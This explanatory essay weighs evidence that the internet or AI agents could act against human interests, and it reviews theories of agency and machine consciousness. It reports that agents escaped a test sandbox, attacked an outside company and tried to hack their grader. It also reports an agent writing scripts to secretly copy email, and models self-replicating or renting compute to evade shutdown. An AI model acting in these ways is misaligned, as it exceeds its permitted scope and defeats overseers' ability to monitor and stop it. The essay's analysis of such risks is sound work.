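# Is There Evidence That the Internet or Its Infrastructure Could Act Against Human Interests?

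## What the concern is and what would count as evidence

In November 2026 the US Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, suggested on Fox News that "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, was behind a week of outages that had grounded flights and disrupted banks and Microsoft's email. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reported that the theory came from an industry contact Mullin would not name, and that Mullin said in the same interview that he was 98% certain no cyberattack was under way.

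The internet is a worldwide collection of separately owned computer networks that exchange data under common rules, called protocols. Almost from the start, it has had accidental failures and carried unwanted programs. Now that AI systems can operate a computer by themselves, some researchers and officials ask whether the internet, or something running on it, could work against the people who depend on it. This question can cover very different fears, such as that the network has become conscious or that a bad software update will close hospitals, and very little evidence is relevant to both.

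The concern runs together at least five claims:

1. The internet as a whole has aims. The network, taken together, steers towards some outcome, changes its behaviour when it needs a different route there, and does so although no person or single program on it is pursuing that outcome.
2. The internet's infrastructure (its machines, cables, protocols and shared services) can fail harmfully by itself. One fault sets off others, and people lose services although nobody attacked anything. This needs no aims at all.
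3. Self-spreading software can escape its makers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help, and its author may have no way to call it back.
4. Algorithms running on the internet pursue targets that hurt users. A company gives a program a target, such as minutes spent on a site, and the program reaches it by means that leave the users worse off.
5. AI agents, which choose their own next steps towards a task, can act through the internet against people's wishes.

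People regularly use evidence for one of these claims to support another. For example, according to Lichtenberg, Mullin passed on a theory that programs which write code and repair themselves could overwhelm systems unable to keep up with their speed. That theory describes AI straining infrastructure until it fails harmfully, not a superintelligence deliberately targeting the airlines, although "I believe that it's the SI" sounds like a claim about the latter.

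### Whose interests

"Against human interests" is vague unless we specify which humans. A system on the internet has an operator, who runs it, and usually users, and it can also affect the rest of the public. The interests of these groups often conflict. A botnet, a set of hijacked machines that carry out an operator's commands, benefits its operator but not the machines' owners. NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices* reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. A video site that keeps people watching until three in the morning also benefits its operator while harming its users. An outage benefits none of these groups. When AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they harmed a company outside the test and didn't benefit OpenAI either.

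Interests also differ from wishes, since someone watching videos at three in the morning may have chosen each one and still be better off asleep. A workable test of whether a system acts against people's interests is whether they would object if they could see what it was doing. It also helps to specify who is affected, because harm to particular groups has a long record, while harm to humanity as a whole has so far only been predicted.

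### How the parts work together

Suppose a woman types the name of her bank's website into her laptop's browser. Computers on the internet are identified by numerical addresses, so the laptop first gets the website's address from a lookup service, part of a worldwide directory called the domain name system. If the lookup fails, she cannot reach the website, even if every computer at the bank is working.

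The laptop then cuts her request into packets, small blocks of data that each carry the addresses of the sender and the destination. Machines called routers look up each packet's destination in a table and pass the packet to the next router until it arrives. Packets from one request can take different paths, and the computers at the two ends put them back in order and resend any that went missing.

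Those tables need constant updating because the internet consists of tens of thousands of separately controlled networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. No central office approves the announcements, which makes the system hard to disable all at once but also means one network's mistaken announcement can misdirect traffic on the other side of the world.

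A bank's website may well run on a computer that the bank does not own. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out processing and storage in large data centres, and a great many businesses depend on the same few suppliers. So although the internet itself has no centre, the services it carries are now fairly centralised. Other kinds of software are similarly concentrated. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* cites the faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024.

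A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its makers never intended. In a classic case, a programmer sets aside memory for a name of 100 characters but forgets to check the length. If an attacker sends 500 characters, the extra ones overwrite neighbouring memory, which can include the record of which instruction the computer should carry out next. An attacker who chooses those characters well can make the computer carry out the attacker's own instructions. Makers repair such mistakes with updates. A vulnerability that attackers find before the maker has a repair ready is called a zero-day. Attackers can also get in without a vulnerability, for example by using a stolen password.

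An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text) that runs in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the model reports the task finished or somebody stops the loop. Nobody writes the steps in advance, whereas the author of a traditional worm has to build in every technique it will try. Agents can also work in groups, or swarms. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, describes agents that split up the work, leave each other notes and try another approach when one fails.

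Where the model runs affects who can stop it. The most capable models need racks of specialised chips, and companies that sell access to these models can monitor their use and cut it off. Other models are open, so anyone can download a copy. No company can then switch that copy off, but whoever runs it still has to find the chips.

### Amodei's warning and the replies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the strongest current version of the claim about AI agents in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He starts from the break-in at Hugging Face, where, by his account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded it. The damage was small, but he worries about a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned, meaning just as ready to act against its makers' wishes. He fears that in 6 to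 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" through a lasting botnet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei calls this a worry and gives no probability for it. His phrase "could be capable" refers only to ability, so for this to happen the swarm would also have to behave as badly as the one in July. Counted from September 2026, his window runs from March to September 2027. He also uses "botnet" more broadly than usual, since the word ordinarily implies a person sending orders and this swarm would direct itself.

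Many security professionals thought the warning overblown. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that Amodei gave few specifics. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told her that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible, even for AI agents, because its networks and technologies differ too much for a single takeover. Dhamani also asked what "take over" would mean in practice, and this ambiguity is the main problem with the warning. The phrase could mean holding millions of devices at once, which Kimwolf's operators have already done, or controlling routing and name lookup for everybody, which no attacker is known to have come close to doing. Diana Kelley of Noma Security is about right when she says, in SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown*, that a takeover of the internet is "a huge leap"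 but that poorly controlled agents running large botnets and doing substantial damage is a credible near-term prospect. A swarm wouldn't need the whole internet to do global harm. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough.

The strongest objection, which Lee raised with Sabin, is that a swarm needs models and chips, while an ordinary botnet runs on stolen devices at almost no cost. Lee sees this as a clear means of control that we have never had over botnets, because the supplier of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and an attacker using an open model has to pay for the computing.

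Developers can reliably shut down a swarm of AI agents only if the agents cannot get computing power for themselves. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technology, told Gulf News that an agent could rent outside machines, or use them without the paying customer's knowledge, and that its developer would then be unable to shut it down. Anthropic raised the same objection in an October post, arguing that small models could get the computing power they need by hijacking cheap devices, as Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reported. But Anthropic's researchers expected such a model to take days to make each copy of itself, according to NDTV.

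Another reply to the forecast is that the danger today comes from people using AI. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told NDTV that the biggest current threat was human attackers using AI to improve their hacks, and that AI systems going rogue were a smaller one. The evidence for this is good. Sabin reported that hackers already use agents for surveillance, extortion and finding zero-days, and Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security told SC Media that his teams see attackers applying known human techniques faster and at larger scale. Banks added that agents had so far invented no new class of attack.

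The reply is probably correct about 2026, but it does not contradict a warning about 2027. Banks's observation also supports Amodei's case as much as it weakens it, because if the known techniques already work, a swarm does not need to invent any. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) treats the two dangers separately. It links misuse by people to the safeguards that developers put around a model, and loss of control to how carefully they train it and how well they can inspect its internal workings. The dispute is mostly over how soon loss of control will become as serious a danger as misuse. Financial interests complicate the dispute on every side. NDTV notes that powerful figures in the White House and Silicon Valley accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of stoking fear to protect their market position, and many of the experts whom reporters asked for comment work for companies that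 sell security.

### Four kinds of evidence

Incidents on real systems whose owners did not agree to them are the best evidence that something can happen despite the defences people actually have, but they are often much weaker evidence of why it happened. The November outages were real, but the claim that AI caused them rests on one anonymous contact. *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages* (Lonsdorf, 2026) reported the Director of National Intelligence's account that they were separate incidents due to maintenance upgrades. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the public was getting "full candor". He may be right, since the owner of a failed system usually writes the account of the failure, but his doubt is not evidence that AI caused the outages.

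Incident counts also need care. The Hindustan Times cites the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The Centre tracks reported incidents, and reports increase when people are paying attention, as they were after the Hugging Face story broke during that period. The count also depends on how loss of control is defined. A United Nations scientific panel describes it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. This behaviour is disturbing, but it would hardly meet the panel's definition.

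A laboratory demonstration shows what a system can do under conditions that the experimenter chose. A success proves that a behavior is possible but is only weak evidence that it is likely. A failure proves even less, because next year's model may succeed. In Anthropic's October experiments, models with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or fewer copied themselves across a simplified test network. They could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Chandrasekaran pointed out that nobody had independently verified the work. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". His criticism is fair in that a result on a test network is far from a real crisis.

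Some cases fall between laboratory tests and real-world incidents. The July break-in began as a test inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and ended on another company's servers. The harm was real, but as Sabin noted, OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test. The case is therefore better evidence about agents without those safeguards than about the agents customers use.

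Expert forecasts can draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, and those with a date can be publicly proven wrong. Anthropic's estimate that small models could be capable of replicating on their own by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate, is useful for both reasons. Amodei's forecast is harder to check because "taking over the entire internet" has no agreed meaning, so he and his critics could both claim in September 2027 that they were right.

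To speculate is to describe how something could happen without estimating how likely it is. Aguirre's scenario, in which an agent rents its own computers and then finds money to keep running, is speculation, but it is worthwhile because researchers can test each step. Greg Notch of the security company Expel complained to Sabin that anyone can produce endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept could become reality. That complaint is fair when people present the plot as a forecast. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University took the possibility of self-spreading AI seriously but cautioned against treating it as a prediction. She said the likelihood is unknown and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

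One document can contain all four kinds. Anthropic's October post took its figures for spread from Kimwolf, a real botnet, and added a laboratory result, an extrapolation to the end of 2026, and a suggestion that replicating models might later seize processors in data centres. Two million infected TV boxes are good evidence that cheap devices are easy to hijack, but they provide no evidence about data centres.

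## What it means for a system to have aims

Whether the internet could want anything, or a swarm of AI agents could attack targets for its own reasons, depends on what it takes to have an aim. It must take more than moving towards an outcome and changing route when necessary, because a river does both when it bends around a hill on its way to the sea, and hardly anyone thinks rivers have aims.

Philosophers have mostly studied agency by starting from deliberate human action, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds. Other accounts start from simpler systems, and four examples are enough to show how these accounts differ: a thermostat that turns on a boiler when the room gets cold, a river, a chess program, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar. In these accounts, "agent" means anything that has aims, which is much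 broader than "AI agent".

### Aims as good predictions

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. A cook who expects a pot to burn if it stays on the stove is relying on physics. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven is relying on its design, and need not know whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then you predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett claims that a system really has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having them.

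A chess program is an easy case for him. Nobody can follow its calculations, but anyone who knows the game can predict that it won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook.

The method doesn't count everything as having aims, because describing a thing that way has to help us predict what it will do. Dennett considers a lectern, which we could describe as a rational being that wants to stay where it is. He rules it out because the description predicts nothing we didn't already know. A river is only a slightly better candidate. Dennett mentions an electrician who protected a pump by reasoning that lightning wants to find the best way to ground, and we could similarly say that a river wants to reach the sea. However, "water runs downhill" usually makes the same predictions, and it is more accurate when they differ. A river that drains into a closed desert basin stays there and evaporates,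 even if the sea is just over a low ridge. If it wanted to reach the sea, we would expect it to find a way across.

Dennett counts a thermostat as having beliefs, but only barely. We could credit it with half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but the same device connected to other equipment would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states are hardly about heat. We could add abilities, such as an eye that recognises shivering people or a way to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything except keeping a room warm, and it would make more sense to say that the device has beliefs about this room. Dennett thinks real beliefs don't suddenly appear at any point in this process.

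One objection is that this makes aims depend on the ignorance of whoever is predicting. Martians with perfect physics could predict our every movement without mentioning what we want. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares through countless different finger movements and vocal vibrations, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description of what the broker wants groups them together. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* makes a similar idea into a requirement called the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but "it wants food" does. A simple thermostat doesn't seem to meet this condition, because it always warms the room by closing the same switch.

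### A statistical test

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. Their observer compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. If the system is a device, it follows a table of reactions, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". If it is an agent, it has a goal and pursues it with some competence. The observer starts out undecided between the two and then applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

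P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that an agent would have behaved this way, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is the same probability for a device, averaged over the possible tables of reactions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than 200 million to 1. Even an inefficient triangle, which took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, came out as an agent. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall came out as a device, although an onlooker might well have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

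Orseau and his co-authors also discuss some real systems informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. The same is true of a river and its bends. Following Dennett, Orseau and his co-authors treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. A go-playing neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a huge list of learned numbers) is clearly an agent on this test, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than the list. A chess program of the same kind would be an agent too. The bacterium probably belongs with the thermostat, because "keep swimming while the sugar gets stronger, otherwise turn" is no more complicated than "get to the sugar".

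The test can detect an aim but cannot identify who has it, which matters for real incidents. The calculation correctly detected that somebody was heading for the magenta balloon. The triangle itself had no aims, because the experimenters could move it along any path they liked.

### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a statistical test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is extremely good at stopping the water, but it isn't trying to, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider. A company that sets its prices to make a profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers had become fussier. They define an agent as a system that would change its rule for choosing what to do if its choices had different effects.

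Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse that can go left or right on ice, where it slips the wrong way one time in four. At first, the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The experimenter then puts it on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn of the change. If the mouse starts going left, it was after the cheese, but if it keeps going right, it just had a habit of going right. The learning trials are essential because a system can't adapt to a change it never learns of.

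The thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, together, as an agent. They treat trained programs the same way, because training would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program no longer learns and generally cannot adapt.

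Chess programs therefore fall into two kinds. If we change the rules so that losing all your pieces wins, a program that searches ahead using the rules we give it will try to lose its pieces, while a neural network with fixed weights will keep playing ordinary chess. Similarly, if we replace the sugar with a chemical that triggers the same sensors but provides no food, a bacterium that steers by the state of its own metabolism should turn away. One that steers by its sensors alone will keep swimming toward the chemical, and only natural selection could correct this, over many generations. The river fails the test because moving the sea to the other side of a ridge wouldn't change which way it flows.

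The causal test is the best of these for investigating harm, because it distinguishes a system that steers toward an outcome from one that reaches it by luck. However, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the investigator must first label some parts of the system as mechanisms (the rules by which its other parts work), and that essentially the same system can count as containing an agent or not, depending on those labels.

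### Whose aims they are

So far it has made no difference where an aim came from. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) distinguishes software agents from ordinary programs. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because the cheques it prints don't normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then lies idle until somebody calls it again. A thermostat and a bacterium both qualify, and computer viruses are one of the paper's three classes of software agent. A chess program should also qualify while it is playing, because each of its moves affects the position it faces next.

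A system can have "its own agenda" in Franklin and Graesser's sense even if another agent designed its goals. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is much stricter. It criticizes definitions like this one for using words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them, and it sets three conditions for agency.

1. The system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by continually rebuilding its own membrane. A robot or a clock is one thing mainly because people find it useful to treat it as one.
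2. It must be the active source of some of its dealings with its environment. A kitten whose mother warms it gets what it needs, but the mother is the one acting. The system doesn't have to supply all the energy, since a bird gliding on the wind acts by making small adjustments to its wings.
3. It must regulate those dealings by norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but serve no such norm, and Barandiaran and his co-authors therefore don't count them as actions.

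A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three. It has to keep feeding and repairing itself or it will stop existing, so there is something it ought to do for its own sake. The thermostat and the chess program fail, because people decided what counts as success and nothing happens to a chess program that loses. The river fails too because, like the planet in their example, it cannot depart from the laws of nature. Their account allows for agents that aren't alive, provided the agent's activity helps to sustain it. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of self-maintenance from the first primitive cells to human beings.

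In the table, italics mark verdicts that seem to follow from an account but that its authors don't give themselves.

| Account | Thermostat | River | Chess program | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Barely | *No* | Yes | *Yes* |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | *No* | *Yes, during a game* | Yes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | *No* | *No* | *No* | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | *No* | *Yes* | *Borderline* |
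| Kenton and colleagues | Only together with its makers | *No* | *If it searches using the rules we give it* | *If it steers by its own metabolism* |

Everyone agrees that a river has no aims. Disagreements about other systems are mostly about whether behaviour that looks aimed is enough, or the system must also be disposed to behave differently when circumstances change, and about whether an aim that people built in belongs to the system. The second question is less important for preventing damage, since a chess program can beat a human player with nothing at stake. It matters a lot for the claim that the internet wants something for itself, which also requires a large group of machines to count as a single agent.

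### Measuring goal-directedness

The table treats having aims mostly as a matter of yes or no. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure by how much the assumption that a system is pursuing a particular goal improves our predictions of its choices, compared with assuming that it chooses at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

MEG = max over m of E[ Σ ( ln m(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

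In this formula, d is a choice the system makes, s is what it can observe at that point, and n is the number of options it has. m is a model of something that pursues the goal, and m(d | s) is the probability the model assigns to choice d in situation s. The natural logarithm, ln, is 0 for a probability of 1 and falls further below 0 as the probability shrinks, so a model's score drops sharply when it assigns a low probability to something the system then does. Random guessing scores ln(1/n), and subtracting this means that a model scores above 0 only if it predicts better than guessing. Σ adds up the differences over all the choices in a task, E averages over the system's actual behavior, and "max over m" selects the model that predicts best.

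Some of the models pursue the goal imperfectly, so a clumsy system can count as pursuing a goal badly. For each level of success the system could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues include the model that achieves exactly that level and otherwise chooses as randomly as possible. Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.

Their example is another mouse, without the ice. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, the mouse can tell which, and it goes left or right. Guessing between the two options scores ln(1/2), or about −0.69. Each model is defined by one number, q, the probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese.

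| Mouse goes towards the cheese | Best q | Average of ln m | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Three times in four | 0.75 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

For the second row, the best model assigns a probability of 0.75 to what the mouse does three-quarters of the time and 0.25 to what it does otherwise. The average log probability is 0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25 = −0.56, and subtracting −0.69 leaves 0.13. So a mouse that gets the cheese three times in four scores less than a fifth of the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that gets it four times in five.

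The score in the last row is intentional. A mouse that never gets the cheese must be avoiding it, and systematically avoiding something takes as much steering as seeking it. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two can put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

Easier goals produce lower scores because reaching them is weaker evidence of trying. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with a cliff and a gusty wind. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when only one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when three squares did.

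The score depends heavily on the conditions of the test. Suppose a mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0 if the cheese changes sides at random, but 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest that deliberately changing the circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, may be one remedy.

The investigator also has to choose which outcome to measure. If the system is steering towards something the investigator didn't think of, its score can be misleadingly low. Any system that behaves predictably, meanwhile, gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would therefore tell us little. This is one reason the dispute over whether language models have aims is hard to settle.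 To calculate a score, the investigator must also be able to try out different behaviour in the system's environment, which is easy with a simulated mouse but impossible with the internet.

MEG does not separate means from ends either. Suppose a program needs a password to open a file, and nothing else it does affects whether the file opens. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in cases like this the program's score for getting the password is at least as high as its score for opening the file. So software that tries hard to obtain passwords, computing power or copies of itself may be pursuing them only as means to something else.

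Finally, the formula doesn't include where the goal came from. A trained mouse, a wild mouse and a toy mouse that someone steers by remote control all score 0.69 if they always reach the cheese. To find the goal's source, we have to look at the system's history.

### Four questions to ask of every case

Investigators can't run these tests on an incident that is already over. They usually have logs, code and the accounts of the people involved, and they can examine that material using four questions based on the tests.

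1. Does the system adapt its means? This is the causal test in practical form, and the unity condition points the same way. If somebody blocks the route a system has been using, we can see whether it finds another route to the same outcome. We also need to know who found it. If a program gets past a new defence because its author sent it an update, the author did the adapting. A program that works through a fixed list of ten methods adapts only until it reaches the end of the list.

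2. Did a person set the outcome? Franklin and Graesser don't mind if someone did, and Barandiaran and his co-authors mind very much, but both need to know. The evidence is in the instructions, the code and the training. The answer is often mixed, because a person can set one target and the system can then pursue something nobody requested as a way of reaching it.

3. Does it register that people object? None of the accounts makes this a condition of having aims, but the causal method shows how to check it, by comparing what the system does when people object with what it does when they don't. A chess program has no way of receiving the message "please stop", so its failure to stop means very little. A system that receives the message may stop, or it may treat the objection as one more obstacle and look for a way round it. The second response is by far the more worrying, and it requires a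 system that can adapt its means.

4. Does it carry on beyond its task? A chess program stops at checkmate. Franklin and Graesser expected software agents to run for long periods, and warned as early as 1996 that mobile ones on the internet "may be beyond calling back by the user". Carrying on is not a sign of an aim by itself, since a boulder also keeps rolling and a program may simply lack an instruction to stop. It becomes one when the system finds new means to an outcome that its task doesn't need.

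The answers can't be combined into a single score. A bacterium has no task and nobody set its outcome, so by those standards it is more independent than any chess program. But it has only a few ways of getting food and cannot register an objection. A chess program adapts far better but poses no danger, because it can only make moves on a board.

A system doesn't have to be conscious for any of these questions to apply to it. It registers an objection, in this sense, if it receives the objection as an input and behaves differently as a result, as a thermostat does when someone turns the dial. Consciousness could affect how we ought to treat the system, but the logs would look the same either way. The system doesn't have to be malicious either. Malice means wanting harm for its own sake, which is an unusual aim, and a system can hurt people while pursuing almost any outcome if it takes no account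 of them. Cholera bacteria, for example, kill people without ill will as they feed and multiply.

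## Whether the internet as a whole could want anything

Long before anyone worried about AI agents, some scientists suggested that the internet itself might develop a mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any system with enough connected parts, interacting in the right way, has a mind. The parts needn't be neurons.
2. The internet has enough parts, and they interact in the right way or soon will.
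3. So the internet has a mind, or may get one.

The fear that the internet could act against us also assumes that such a mind would have aims and that they would conflict with ours. The argument's best-known supporters mostly didn't claim that. The Kurzweil Library's *Could the net become self-aware?* (2009) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought the internet might already have a degree of consciousness. He added that humanity's prospects were probably better if a purposeful internet mind emerged.

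### The resemblance to a brain

Terry Sejnowski, a computational neurobiologist at the Salk Institute, compared the internet to the brain in *Times Higher Education* when the internet was, by his count, 37 years old. He estimated that its capacity to communicate was approaching that of the cerebral cortex, the most interconnected part of the brain, and that it held a comparable amount of data. It adjusts the routes its packets take and sends them through hubs, as the cortex does with its signals. It also has a daily rhythm, with traffic falling after sunset, mainly because its users go to bed. Sejnowski also noted that the internet provides answers only to the questions people think to ask.

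The neuroscientist Christof Koch, in Scientific American's *Is Consciousness Universal?*, estimated that the internet has perhaps 10¹⁹ transistors, about as many as there are synapses (connections between neurons) in 10,000 human brains. But size is weak evidence of consciousness. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is packed with neurons yet seems to contribute little to consciousness, so Koch says in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?* that having many neurons doesn't guarantee it.

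According to *The Sentient Web* (Huhns, 2003), the web already had more than enough raw capacity for human-level sentience but lacked senses and ways of acting on the physical world. People have since connected cameras, cars and heating systems to it, so this objection is now somewhat weaker. However, a doorbell camera sends its pictures to the company that runs the service, and no part of the network combines them with everybody else's into one view of the world.

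Francis Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, has developed the idea furthest in his work on the "global brain". He defines it as the adaptive network formed by everyone on the planet and the technologies that connect them. He compares society to an organism and this network to its nervous system. In *The Global Brain*, he explains that intelligence emerges when people and devices discover useful links and selectively reinforce them. For example, if thousands of programmers recommend the same answer to a question, the next programmer finds it first. His historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, adds that no individual, organisation or machine is in control.

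Heylighen's global brain is a plausible description of how people solve problems online, but it is weak support for the internet having a mind of its own, because people do much of the thinking. If the global brain harmed people, that would look a lot like a society harming its own members, which also happened before the internet existed.

According to the Kurzweil Library, Heylighen thought the internet could become conscious within a decade if people put as much effort into this as they had put into social networking sites. The forecast is hard to disprove because it depended on that effort, but the decade ended in 2019 without any generally accepted sign of a conscious internet.

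### Integrated information

Koch's remarks about the internet rest on integrated information theory, which the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory identifies consciousness with the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera with a million light sensors can distinguish an enormous number of scenes, but each sensor responds only to the light that reaches it, so none of that information is integrated.

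The amount of integrated information is called phi (φ). Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, use a version that we can write like this:

φ = Σ H(part before | part now) − H(whole before | whole now)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a system's earlier state once we know its present state. Σ adds up that uncertainty for the parts, each taken alone. The theory requires splitting the system into the two parts that are most independent of each other.

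Take two machines, each equally likely to be on or off to begin with. There is only one way to split them.

| What the machines do at each step | Parts, added up | Whole | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each switches on or off at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each copies the other's state | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, an observer can learn everything about a machine's past by looking at both machines together, but nothing by looking at that machine alone. Engel and Malone applied an approximate version of phi to one-minute samples of traffic from a single internet backbone (a main trunk line), taken about every six months for six years. They recorded which machines sent a packet in each tenth of a second. Phi rose steadily, even though they compared the same number of machines each time.

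This measurement suggests that machines on the internet have come to depend on each other more. Engel and Malone say it doesn't prove that groups can be conscious. It is even weaker evidence that the internet wants anything, since two machines that mindlessly copy each other score 2 bits on the same measure.

Koch was once enthusiastic about larger minds. *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable* (Popova, 2012) quotes a passage from his 2012 book in which he predicts that humanity and its computers will join in a "planetary Übermind". According to Gizmodo, he also told *The Atlantic* that a conscious internet was possible in principle. In his Scientific American essay, he described the idea that today's internet has subjective experience as "completely speculative", though conceivable.

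But the theory gives at least two reasons to doubt it. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a system needs feedback to have any phi, because if signals only pass forward, the whole generates nothing beyond its parts. Packets move forward from router to router, but routers also exchange information about routes and the receiving computer sends back acknowledgements, so the internet does have some feedback. The bigger obstacle is that the theory applies to physical components rather than software. The transistors in an ordinary computer are sparsely connected, so the computer has only tiny, fragmented areas of integration, even if it is running a perfect simulation of a brain.

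Tononi and Koch apply integrated information theory to the internet in an endnote to *Consciousness* (2014). They say the transistors most likely wouldn't form a large integrated system within one computer, let alone across many. The network might have a high phi, the theory's measure of integrated information, if we treated each computer as a single element and made it more or less likely to switch on depending on how many others were on. But they say this is "certainly not the way the Internet works right now".

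The other reason is the theory's exclusion rule. When one integrated system contains another, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Koch concludes that a group mind could exist only if its members lost their individual consciousness. So if Heylighen's global brain, which includes all of us, were conscious, none of us would be individually conscious. Koch's planetary Übermind likewise seems possible only if we stop being conscious individuals.

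Critics of the idea that the internet is conscious shouldn't rely too heavily on this either, because, as Engel and Malone note, researchers haven't agreed that phi measures consciousness even in humans. But anyone who cites the theory as support for an internet mind also has to accept the parts of it that count against one.

### If the United States is conscious

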